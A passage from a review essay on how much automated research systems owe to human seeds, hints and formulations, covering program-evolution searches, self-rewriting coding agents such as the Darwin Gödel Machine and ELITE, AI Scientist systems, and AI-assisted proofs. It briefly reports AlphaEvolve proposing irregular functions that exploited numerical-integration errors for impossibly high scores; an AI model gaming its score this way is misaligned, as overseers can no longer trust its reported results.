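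Measuring how much of a result was already in the human seed would require tuning the starting program itself and comparing its score with the final score. Pelleriti and colleagues report this comparison only for programs from the middle of a run, so their result concerns only the work after the start. They found that an optimiser can often replace the late part of a run on mathematical tasks. The radio controller that improved so much after a single coefficient changed fits this pattern.

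### Evolution against repeated sampling

Gideoni and colleagues tested whether the evolutionary part is needed. Their simplest baseline sends a model the same prompt up to 2,000 times, with no starting program or earlier programs to build on, and keeps the best result. A second baseline, sequential sampling, asks for 20 programs, then shows the model three that ran without errors, chosen at random regardless of score, and asks for 20 more. It repeats this for ten generations, then starts over.

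They compared these with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, on nine problems from the original AlphaEvolve paper. All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models and similar prompts with little expert knowledge, and each had the $20 budget mentioned earlier. AlphaEvolve's own results come from an unknown and probably much larger budget. Five of the nine problems show the range of outcomes:

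| Problem | Record before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Random sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty inequality (lower is better) | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Packing 26 circles (higher is better) | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn, 11 points (higher) | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.14465 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
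| Kissing number, 11 dimensions (higher) | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Over all nine problems, sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six and random sampling did so on four. The first version of this work, Gideoni, Tang and colleagues' *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2025), had reported that random sampling did so on eight. In the extended version, they adjusted some of ShinkaEvolve's settings because the defaults were not competitive, which may explain part of the difference. They could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

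The results suggest that ShinkaEvolve's machinery adds little on these problems at this budget, but they don't show that simple sampling is enough to make discoveries. On the kissing number problem, which is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping, all three $20 methods fell more than 150 spheres short of what mathematicians had already found. Of the nine earlier records that Gideoni and colleagues list, ShinkaEvolve and sequential sampling each beat four, random sampling beat two, and AlphaEvolve beat all nine. AlphaEvolve's advantage could come from a bigger budget, better expert advice or a better search, but outsiders can't tell how much each contributed because the system is closed.

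The human input is easier to see in the circle-packing runs. Once the centres of the circles are fixed, finding the largest radii is a routine calculation. When Gideoni and colleagues put a function for that calculation into the prompt, random sampling of 1,000 programs reached 2.63598, the same as ShinkaEvolve's best result.

Expert code in the starting program was less reliable. ShinkaEvolve reached 2.63598 in all three runs from a minimal program that places tiny circles at fixed positions. It fell short in two of three runs from its usual starting program, which arranges the circles in rings and computes their radii. All three runs succeeded again when the prompt also described good and bad solutions. The better starting program seems to have led the search towards ring-like arrangements, and a few sentences of advice were enough to correct this. The differences could also be luck, since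 there were only three runs per condition.

Evolution had no clear advantage in two other areas that Gideoni and colleagues tested. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system built for machine-learning competitions, in six of ten such competitions with a 24-hour limit. The baselines needed an extra debugging step in these competitions because first attempts almost never ran.

The other test was to design scaffolds, the prompts and control code around a language model, for questions from AIME, an American mathematics contest. Each search scored its candidates on the 30 questions from 2024, asking each question three times. Every scaffold found by a search was more than 10% less accurate on the 2025 questions. Those questions were probably harder, but accuracy fell by only about 5% for a handwritten scaffold that just asks the model the same question several times and takes the most common answer.

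This is the winner's luck described earlier, and more testing reduced it. When Gideoni and colleagues scored the scaffolds again with ten repetitions, even their 2024 accuracy was lower than the searches had reported. They then changed random sampling to re-test promising scaffolds on more questions before choosing one. The resulting scaffold did about as well on the 2025 questions as the simple human idea of asking ten times and voting, but no better.

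### The formulation as a human contribution

All the methods in the table reached exactly the same value on the uncertainty inequality. Gideoni and colleagues took this as a sign that the formulation, rather than the search, limited the result. The problem concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the same function as a mixture of frequencies. The aim is to choose the function, subject to certain conditions, so that both stop being negative as close to zero as possible.

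A program can't search over all functions, so somebody has to choose a family. AlphaEvolve used one from an earlier mathematical paper, built from four terms of a type called Hermite polynomials. Gideoni and colleagues used eight terms and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors, which led to the improvement described earlier. Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve work on the same problem with a different family, based on Laguerre polynomials, which mathematicians had also used before. Together, the two studies give this picture:

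| Family of functions | Who or what searched it | Bound (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Hermite, four terms | Mathematicians | 0.3523 |
| Hermite, four terms | AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines | 0.3521 |
| Hermite, eight terms | ShinkaEvolve and both baselines | 0.3482 |
| Laguerre | Mathematicians | 0.3283 |
| Laguerre, with 12 adjustable roots | AlphaEvolve | 0.3216 |
| Unpublished work | Mathematicians | 0.3102 |

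AlphaEvolve's 0.3521 was a record only for its own formulation, since mathematicians had already done much better with another. Automated search gained 0.0002 within the four-term family, while moving to the Laguerre family gained more than a hundred times as much. AlphaEvolve then improved on the mathematicians' published Laguerre result by 0.0067, partly because it could adjust more roots. The unpublished result is better still, and the function behind it suggests that the best solution may lie outside both families. Georgiev and colleagues write that finding it might need a different setup.

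Gideoni and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty in such problems is designing a good search space, which experts do, and that the search itself is secondary. This seems right for the uncertainty inequality, but it is harder to extend to the sums-and-differences problem, where AlphaEvolve raised the record from 1.14465 to 1.1584 by maximising a formula from the earlier human work. Although people had supplied the formulation there too, the search clearly mattered, because the $20 searches could not get close to the old record. Mathematicians later reached 1.173 with methods closer to the original ones.

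Some human formulation is easy to overlook because it carries over from one problem to the next, so it would not appear in a comparison of starting programs. For their first problem, Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve to write a mathematical function directly. It did poorly, and it eventually proposed highly irregular functions that exploited errors in the numerical integration to get impossibly high scores. They later settled on what they call search mode, in which AlphaEvolve writes a program that spends a fixed time, say 100 seconds, looking for a solution and trying to improve on the best found so far. They also restricted the solutions to step functions with steps of a fixed size. With these two decisions in place, AlphaEvolve improved all the earlier bounds they tried on related problems.

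### What expert hints changed

The simple programs that AlphaEvolve started from in this study could be very weak. In one case, the first program gave a bound below 1, although a single interval is enough to get 1. What varied more was the advice in the prompt. Georgiev and colleagues report several problems that they ran both with and without a hint, as in the Nikodym example:

| Problem | Without the hint | The hint | With the hint | For comparison |
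|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference bases (lower is better) | Did not beat 2.6571 | Code for a known construction | 2.6390 | 2.6571, earlier record |
| Erdős discrepancy (longer is better) | 200 | Try multiplicative sequences | 380 | 1,160, proven optimum |
| Hardy–Littlewood inequality (higher is better) | 1.5 | Ideas from a published construction | About 1.533 | 1.5675, proven optimum |

A difference base is a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to *n*, and the goal is to use as few numbers as possible. AlphaEvolve set a new record, but only after the researchers gave it correct code for Singer difference sets, a classical construction. The discrepancy problem asks for a long sequence of +1s and −1s in which the running sum of every *d*-th term stays between −2 and 2, for every *d*. Giving AlphaEvolve a hint nearly doubled the length it reached in the same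 amount of time, but the result was still only a third of the optimum. For the Hardy–Littlewood inequality, its improved solutions were essentially variations on the hint it was given.

This matches their general impression that AlphaEvolve tries to "squeeze the most out of the advice it was given" while keeping the gist of that advice, and that it always did much better when the user was an expert on the problem. That impression comes from a few people who were also getting better at prompting, not from a controlled comparison.

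AlphaEvolve did not always need human hints. Another problem asks for a set of whole numbers that has many different sums but few different differences, and AlphaEvolve raised the lower bound from 1.0598 to 1.1219 without hints. On a closely related problem, also without hints, it reached only about 1.21, although mathematicians already had a construction that gives 1.2715. It may have fallen short because a known high-dimensional pattern solves this second problem, and a search that adjusts sets of integers is unlikely to find it. On most of the 67 problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result or came close.

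In one case, the search led the people running it to find their own mistake. Georgiev and colleagues believed they knew exactly which pairs of constants make a certain inequality about polynomials true, and used AlphaEvolve to try to confirm this by ruling out all the others. It failed to rule out some of them. When they looked at the polynomials AlphaEvolve had used, they realised that they had overlooked a consequence of one of their own conditions. From this they proposed two new inequalities, and another mathematician later proved both. People set up the question and interpreted the answer, but nothing they had put in contained the correction.

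These experiments used models from 2025. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) describes newer systems as more autonomous and mentions an internal OpenAI model with ten results on longstanding problems. It is therefore unclear how much such models still gain from a hint, and repeating the comparisons with and without hints would be an easy way to find out.

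### Which ideas were already in the model

A complete record of a search shows which edit raised the score, but not whether the idea behind that edit was new or came from the model's training data.

Repeating the step does not settle this either. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 points where a run had set a new best score and gave a model the same prompt ten more times. Nearly all the new programs ran, and although almost none matched the original, in the median case they reached 76% of its score. A breakthrough is therefore not always a single lucky program. But the 76% is a share of the whole score, not of the improvement, so a model can score well by returning one of the earlier programs included in the prompt. In one example, the repeated attempts tended to return to the parent program and still reached 96% of the original's score.

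Georgiev and colleagues addressed the question more directly by including problems with known answers. One was the classical Hausdorff–Young inequality, for which the best function is the bell-shaped Gaussian. AlphaEvolve proposed the Gaussian immediately or after one or two iterations, and the researchers took this as a sign that the model had recognised the problem.

In a task based on the prime number theorem, AlphaEvolve was told only that the hidden score had something to do with number theory. It still used the Möbius function, a standard tool in that field that is known to work well here. Its final score was 0.938, below the 0.993 that mathematicians reached by the same method in the nineteenth century. Withholding the problem's name made it harder to recall the answer, but a model trained on number theory would probably try the Möbius function anyway.

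On the Hardy–Littlewood inequality, by contrast, the models did not seem to connect the score with the published work. Without hints, AlphaEvolve reached 1.5 when it had to find a general pattern and 1.508 in search mode, but never the true value. We would expect this if its quick successes elsewhere came from memory. But the problem is also harder, since natural candidates such as Gaussians and step functions are not optimal, so the comparison is only suggestive. An edit that introduces a Gaussian appears in a trace as a change of structure whether the model derived it or had read the answer many times.

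## Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds or run their own experiments

In the searches described so far, a language model edits a program that packs circles or places parcels, while the code that calls the model, known as the scaffold, mostly stays as people wrote it. Several groups have applied the search to the scaffold itself. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes changing the scaffold from retraining the model, and notes that scaffold changes are usually faster and easier to undo. A coding agent can edit its own scaffold because the scaffold is ordinary code.

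### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduced the system that much of the later work extends. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical system that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Nobody can produce such proofs in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) tests each change on coding tasks instead.

The DGM begins with one deliberately simple agent that people wrote. It has a fixed model and two tools, one that runs commands and one that views or edits whole files. In each round, the search picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The parent reads the logs of its own test results and proposes one new feature. It then receives the proposal as a coding task and implements it in its own code, producing a new agent. The new agent attempts ten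 benchmark tasks, and more if it does well. It enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, which involves fixing problems in existing Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which involves writing solutions in several programming languages. The final Polyglot agent scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used to guide the search, so the 30.7% from the full benchmark is more reliable.

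Zhang and colleagues also ran the search with one part removed at a time. In one version, the original agent did all the editing and its descendants only solved tasks, which reproduces an earlier approach called ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems). Scores rose at first and then levelled off. The other version had no archive, so the search always modified the latest agent, and one bad change made later progress harder. The full system beat both versions on both benchmarks. Two ancestors of its best SWE-bench agent scored below their own parents, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

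In the version with a fixed editor, the human-written seed agent makes every change. This version's early plateau suggests that the seed agent limits the search when nothing can replace it. But all the runs began with that same agent, so they do not show how much the final result depends on it. People also wrote the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive, and the DGM cannot edit those rules.

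### Did it discover anything new?

On SWE-bench, the DGM's evolved agent performed about as well as the best human-designed open-source agent whose results the benchmark's team had reproduced, but worse than the best closed systems. On Polyglot, the starting agent was worse than Aider, a representative open-source coding assistant that people had developed against that benchmark for a year, but the evolved agent was far better than Aider.

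Its discoveries look like techniques people already used, though. The evolved agents view selected lines of a file and replace specific strings, where the original handled only whole files. They also attempt a task several times, take earlier attempts into account, and use another model to choose the best solution. Zhang and colleagues list self-reflection and memory among the building blocks of hand-built agents. The model's training data probably described such techniques, even though the starting code contained none of them.

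The search was still useful because it showed which techniques helped this agent and how to implement them. Different implementations of the same editing feature led to very different scores, so knowing the idea was not enough.

### Two successors in 2026

Each change in the DGM responds to an agent's record on a single task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent compare two of its own attempts at different tasks, or its own attempt with one by an agent from another branch of the archive. The paper tests this against the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), which chooses parents by how well their descendants perform. Both searches used a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, the same starting agent, 200 task attempts and 24 self-modifications.

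On 60 SWE-bench tasks, HGM raised the score from 68.3% to 73.3%, and the Mendel Gödel Machine (MGM) raised it to 78.3%, solving three more tasks than HGM. The gap was much wider on Polyglot, where HGM raised the score from 50.8% to 77.9% and MGM raised it to 93.2%. MGM makes two kinds of comparison that HGM does not. When Liu and colleagues removed only one of them, the comparison between branches, MGM's Polyglot score fell to 74.6%, below HGM's. Differences of a few points may therefore be chance, and the researchers acknowledge that they could do few repeated runs.

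They varied the distance between the starting agent and a perfect one only in a simulation, in which an agent is a list of *L* design choices, *d* of them wrong, and each task needs *k* of the choices to be right. The chance of solving a task is ((*L* − *d*)/*L*)^*k*. With 20 choices, 4 of them wrong, and 3 needed per task, this is 51%, and correcting two of the errors raises it to 73%. MGM came out ahead from both near and distant starts whenever the extra comparisons made its edits more accurate. The simulation is weak evidence about real starting agents, though, because its search can correct each error separately and so can never get stuck in the wrong family of designs, the way the searches for cache policies did.

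*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) removes a different human input, the benchmark that guides the search. Its system, ELITE, prompts the agent for seven separate improvements to its own code and implements each on a fresh copy. The agent then reads all seven versions, decides which changes fit together, and writes one new agent that combines them. Simple automatic checks confirm that the new agent runs and can use its tools. The process repeats for ten generations without any agent attempting a benchmark task.

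The comparison of ELITE with the DGM and HGM used a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Pro, a harder version of SWE-bench. The DGM and HGM each used about 800 task attempts. All three systems began with the DGM's starting scaffold and the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Agent | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
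| After the DGM | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| After HGM | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| After ELITE | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 |

The DGM and HGM gained almost nothing outside the tasks that had guided them, which looks like overfitting. But overfitting cannot be the whole explanation, because ELITE also gained far more on SWE-bench Pro than elsewhere, even though it never used scores from that benchmark. The starting scaffold may have been a worse fit for those tasks.

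When Ren and colleagues tested the intermediate agents from one run, they found that most of the gain came in the first step. Six of the seven initial changes, each implemented separately, raised the score from 60.0% to between 76.7% and 83.3%, while the seventh nearly broke the agent. The combined agent scored 81.7%, and later generations added only five points. The model found a 20-point improvement on its first attempt, without feedback, so it probably already knew what simple coding agents lack. Without a benchmark, the search relies more heavily on what the model learned from human work. The search also needs the human-written checks. When the researchers removed them, the final score was 59.4%, no better than the start.

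The second experiment started from mini-swe-agent, an established open-source scaffold, and used Claude Opus 5.5 as the model. The scaffold's score rose from 71.7% to 83.3% on SWE-bench Pro, by 8 points on SWE-bench Verified, and by 6 points on Polyglot. ELITE can therefore improve a scaffold that people have already refined. But the two experiments used different models as well as different scaffolds, so comparing them can't show how much the starting scaffold matters. Testing that would require running both scaffolds with the same model.

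### How much comes from the model

Moving a scaffold to a different model without further changes is a rough way to separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. Zhang et al. and Liu et al. both did this on SWE-bench Verified, the version of SWE-bench that people have checked for unsolvable tasks.

| Search that produced the scaffold | Model solving the tasks | Starting scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
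|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (used in the search) | 20.0 | 50.0 |
| DGM | o3-mini | 23.0 | 33.0 |
| DGM | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0 | 59.5 |
| MGM | Qwen3.6-35B (used in the search) | 68.3 | 78.3 |
| MGM | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.0 | 66.7 |
| MGM | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 45.0 | 75.0 |

The evolved scaffolds helped every model, so the searches did more than adapt to one model's quirks. But the gain ranged from 10 to 40 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than its predecessor with the starting scaffold but much better with the evolved one. The two DeepSeek models show the same pattern. A poor scaffold can hide the advantage of a better model, so we can't attribute a fixed share of the score to the model and the rest to the scaffold.

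In the ELITE experiments, the model mattered more than the self-improvement. With the same starting scaffold, the DeepSeek model solved 60.0% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks before any changes, while Qwen-3.7-Plus solved 33.3% and reached only 50.0% after the best of its three searches. Newer models also start roughly where the DGM finished after 80 rounds. With simple starting scaffolds, the 2026 models in these studies solved between 45% and 68% of their SWE-bench Verified tasks. However, the studies used different subsets of tasks, and Zhang and colleagues note that models have probably seen this benchmark in training, so newer models may partly be remembering solutions.

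Bobadilla-Suarez (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, argues that rewriting a fixed model's tools, tests and way of dividing up tasks can widen the set of problems it solves, although the model eventually limits how far this can go. The results above fit this claim, but the essay only proposes an experiment to test it. None of these comparisons measures the human contribution inside the model, because every model in them learned from human code, and swapping one for another changes that contribution without removing it.

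### A few lines of human values

A scaffold can also contain instructions unrelated to a particular task. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) tested whether a short statement of values changes the programs an agent writes. Claude Opus 5 improved a program over 15 sessions of up to 30 minutes, and the researchers' software restored the same statement before each session. The four statements expressed openness to change, conservation, self-enhancement and self-transcendence, from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values. The openness statement, for example, tells the agent to "prefer the bold transformation" to a safe, small adjustment. Control runs had either a sentence saying that the agent has no values or unrelated text of similar length. Each condition had ten runs on each of six tasks.

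Liang and colleagues measured the effect as the chance that a run with a given statement beats a run without values, minus the chance of the reverse. Over all tasks, this was +0.38 for openness and −0.27 for conservation. For the unrelated text it was −0.06, which is consistent with no effect. On one programming-contest problem, every openness run beat every conservation run. The conservation runs all kept a column-based search, while the openness runs all used one of two other methods.

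This complicates the earlier evidence that searches stay close to their starting programs. An agent may be able to find another design but keep the existing one out of caution, which a few lines of text can change. But the problem formulation limits this effect. In the game 2048, the differences between conditions were less than half as large when the agent could only tune a fixed game engine as when it could write the whole program.

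Liang and colleagues conclude that people still need to design the values. On the contest problem, letting the agent revise its own values cut the differences between conditions to about a third, as openness did worse than before and conservation did better. They also had a research agent write one set of values from papers on AI and another from papers on self-improvement. Neither set gave a detectable gain over having no values.

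The evidence for human design is weaker than this suggests. A language model drafted the four original statements, which the researchers then edited, and only openness clearly helped overall. Conservation and self-transcendence made results worse. The researchers tested the literature-based values on just two tasks, and on one of them, 2048, openness had not helped either. The experiment does suggest that the literature can be a conservative seed. The values drawn from it were often cautious, like the conservation statement, perhaps because a summary of many papers keeps their safest and most common advice.

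The effect also depends on the model. Openness still outperformed conservation with the cheaper Claude Sonnet, but not with Haiku, the weakest model tested, which made little progress with either.

### AI Scientists with and without a template

Other agents run machine-learning experiments without changing their scaffolds. The first version of the AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI released in 2024, started from a working code template that people had to write for each topic. One template trained a small language model on the works of Shakespeare. The system proposed variations on the template's experiment, edited the code, ran it and wrote a paper about the results.

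*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) removed this requirement by having the system produce its own equivalent of the template. The system begins with a proposal that resembles a paper's abstract, checks it against a database of published work, and writes the first script itself. It then builds a working prototype, tunes it, runs the main experiments and tests which parts matter. At each of these stages it tries many versions of the code, and a language model picks one to start the next stage.

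In *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) report submitting three papers written by an AI system to a workshop at a major machine-learning conference. One received an average score of 6.33, high enough for acceptance at the workshop, which took 70% of submissions. The researchers withdrew it, as planned, and judged that none of the three was good enough for the main conference. People did not edit the papers, but they selected promising outputs at every stage and gave the system the workshop's theme, the limitations of deep learning. The paper that scored 6.33 described an idea that had failed to help.

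The blogger lovkush, in *Are Sakana lying about the independence on code templates?*, quotes a note from the project's code repository. In it, the developers write that the second version, which dropped the template, "doesn't necessarily produce better papers", especially if a strong template is available. They describe the first version's success rates as high and the second's as lower, but give no figures. The second version also takes on more open-ended work, so losing the template is not the only reason for its lower success rate.

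The second version may not be entirely free of human code either. The blogger lovkush found that its prompt for generating ideas still asks for proposals that can start "from the provided codebase". The example files contained general code for loading data and training a network. The blogger was not certain of this reading, and such code is much less specific than the original templates. If the reading is right, the second version does without a template for each topic but still uses some human starting code.

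In *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2026) gave their system much more to start with. They compared an AI reviewer's scores for papers from four systems.

| System | What it starts from | Review score |
|---|---|---|
| First AI Scientist | Code template | 3.30 |
| AI Scientist-v2 | General idea | 2.75 |
| AI Researcher | 15–20 existing papers | 3.25 |
| Jr. AI Scientist | One published paper and its code | 5.75 |

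The first two scores fit the developers' note, and Jr. AI Scientist's large lead suggests that a strong seed helps. But Jr. AI Scientist also used a newer coding agent that can handle projects with many files. AI Researcher could handle such projects too, but the two AI Scientists could not. Jr. AI Scientist also received the source text of the published paper, so its score may partly reflect experiments and explanations that people had already worked out. Running one system with and without the published paper would separate these effects.

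Results also depend on the underlying model. Yamada and colleagues ran the template-free AI Scientist with a range of models and found that papers from newer models scored higher. The scores came from an automated reviewer, but its decisions on human papers agreed with the actual decisions about as well as two groups of human reviewers agree with each other.

### Rewriting the experiment or tuning it

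Some experiments have a clear score, whereas the quality of a paper is hard to measure. In *autoresearch*, a project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, an agent repeatedly edits the script that trains a small language model. Each version of the script trains the model for five minutes, and the score is the number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better.

*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compares such agents with older methods that use no language model and only tune settings such as the learning rate and the number of layers. A program extracted 14 settings from Karpathy's script, and people chose the range for each. Every method started from his configuration and had 24 hours of training time on one GPU. The results are averages over three runs.

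| Method | What it could change | Best score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's script, unchanged | – | 0.991 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Any of the training code | 0.9826 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | Any of the training code | 0.9814 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | Any of the training code | 0.9770 |
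| TPE, a classical tuning method | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Centaur, a hybrid, with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

Ferreira and colleagues used TPE to tune the human starting program, a comparison missing from Pelleriti and colleagues' work on the tuning gap. Tuning improved the script by about 0.0142, and the best code-editing agent improved it by about 0.0140. Ferreira and colleagues write that the agent still falls short of TPE, but the difference is about a tenth of the variation between runs, so the two are effectively tied and the tuning gap is close to zero. The agent could change the architecture, the optimiser and the training loop, but it did not measurably outperform tuning 14 numbers in Karpathy's design.

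The agents that could change only the settings stayed close to where they started. With every setting rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the Qwen agent moved an average distance of 0.057 between trials, compared with 0.413 for TPE and 1.382 for random search. The Qwen agent finished behind random search, even though more than half of the random trials ran out of memory. This is some of the most direct evidence of an agent staying near its seed, although it comes from a mid-sized model with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

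The study covers one task, and its agents could not search for papers or use tools. Its strongest model is also older than Claude Opus 5.5, which the ELITE experiments used. The choice of model made a large difference for code editing. A Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters did not improve the script.

The best results came from Centaur, which combines the two approaches. A classical method called CMA-ES tracks a promising region of settings and samples new ones from it. In 30% of trials, a language model is given that region and the recent results and can replace the proposed settings. In one case, it chose a memory-saving attention pattern and rounded the batch sizes to powers of two, which suit the hardware. The model could have learned to do this from people's writing about training neural networks, which CMA-ES does not draw on. But when the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model controlled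 80% of the trials, the score worsened to 0.9902, nearly as bad as the unchanged script's.

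## AI proofs and the human mathematics behind them

In 2026 AI systems settled several conjectures that people had tried to prove for decades, including the Riemann hypothesis. The literature contained no proof of them, so these results are harder to credit to earlier human work than a faster training script or a better coding agent would be. Those may owe most of their quality to the human design they started from. Automated research can therefore reach results that people had not. It is less clear which ideas came from the AI, which from the people working with it, and which from earlier papers.

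### What a computer can check

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a problem has an exact statement and a computer can check the answer. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes every step in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from the axioms. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem holds "regardless of how the proof was found" (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). An AI can therefore try thousands of arguments without a person reading any of them, but much alignment research cannot be checked this way.

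Until recently, experts took so long to translate an argument into Lean that Lean's check was of little use during the search for a proof. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, this changed in the summer of 2026. In early September, a group of Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of code in 11 days. By November, the same job took 30 hours. A model that can translate its own arguments this quickly can use Lean to find its mistakes while it is still searching for a proof.

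People still choose the statement to be proved, and Lean would also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. This risk was small for the Riemann hypothesis because people had already written a formal definition of it in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Volunteers confirmed that the AI's theorem used that definition, and read it themselves to check that its meaning was correct.

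The check also doesn't show where an argument came from, since a proof copied from a textbook passes as easily as a new one. Evidence of a proof's origin comes mostly from what the participants report and what specialists recognise from the literature.

### Two refutations that began with a question

The unit distance conjecture is about how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when *n* points are placed in a plane. A square grid gives many such pairs if the unit is chosen well. On a large grid with spacing 1, a typical point has 4 others at distance 1 but 12 at distance 5, since 5² + 0² and 3² + 4² both equal 25. Shrinking that grid to a fifth of its size therefore gives about 6*n* pairs one unit apart. On bigger grids, other distances give each point even more partners, but the number of partners per point grows very slowly. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős conjectured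 that no arrangement does much better than these grids.

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* says the proof came from a "straightforward query to a chatbot", and calls it the first AI proof that a top journal would probably have published if people had written it alone. If a query was all it took, people supplied the question and, through the training data, the literature, but hardly any research direction. The proof is therefore some of the best evidence that an AI can choose its own route to an important result.

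The experts who commented called the method "clever" and "elegant". Those are judgements of quality, and they could apply as easily to a well-chosen combination of known tools as to a new idea.

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps whose outputs are polynomials in their inputs, such as the map that sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*). Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches a small region around each point, is 1 everywhere. Another polynomial map, which sends (*u*, *v*) to (*u* − *v*², *v*), undoes it. The conjecture was that any polynomial map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere has a polynomial inverse. The condition on the determinant guarantees that no two nearby points land in the same place, and the conjecture extends this to points far apart.

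In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. Monash Lens' *hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx* explains that the map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends several points to the same place. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. The two-dimensional case remains open.

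In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map with a second proof assistant, Isabelle. They note that Alpöge's announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with the work that led to the map. On this account, people chose the problem and the AI did most of the rest.

The counterexample's formula offers few clues about how the model found it. Specialists can compare the argument in a proof with earlier ones, but a counterexample is just a short expression that happens to work. The mathematician Terence Tao observed in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it. A map in three variables with terms up to degree four has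 105 coefficients, so even if each could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10⁵⁰ maps to try.

So Claude must have narrowed the search somehow. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, in *Jacobian Conjecture*, found that a few simple properties explain which combinations of variables appear in the counterexample, but not their coefficients. Someone who had guessed the combinations could get equations for the coefficients by requiring the determinant to be constant. This route is plausible, but the three researchers worked it out when they already knew the counterexample, and Claude may have taken another.

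### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. A von Mangoldt sum adds the natural logarithm of *p* for each whole number up to *X* that is a power of a prime *p*. The total is always close to *X*. For *X* = 1,000,000 it is about 999,587, an error of 413. The hypothesis is equivalent to saying that the error never grows much faster than √*X*, which is 1,000 here. Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859 in a different form, that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on one line.

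In August 2026 Anthropic reported its first attempt to have Claude resolve the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but as a by-product it built on decades of human research to raise the share of zeros proven to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Scientific American reported that Claude tried 650 ideas that did not work, with 60 subordinate agents vetting them, while the people involved offered little more than encouragement. The number theorist James Maynard saw no way for any of these approaches to prove the hypothesis itself. Even a proof that 100% of the zeros lie on the line would have left room for rare exceptions.

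A human guided the successful attempt, which came three months later. On November 20, Alpöge released a proof he had found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes much of the accompanying note, in which Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov.

Stepanov's method proves a version of the hypothesis that concerns curves over finite number systems, where the problem is to show that a curve doesn't have too many points. In simplified form, it works as follows:

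1. Construct a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere but is zero at each of the curve's *N* points.
2. Arrange for each of these zeros to have multiplicity *m*, which means roughly that the polynomial's first *m* − 1 derivatives are zero there too.
3. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counted with multiplicity. So *Nm* ≤ *D*, and the curve has at most *D*/*m* points.

For example, with degree 1,000 and multiplicity 10, there can be at most 100 points. The second step is what makes this hard to carry over to ordinary primes, because nobody knows a useful way to differentiate a whole number.

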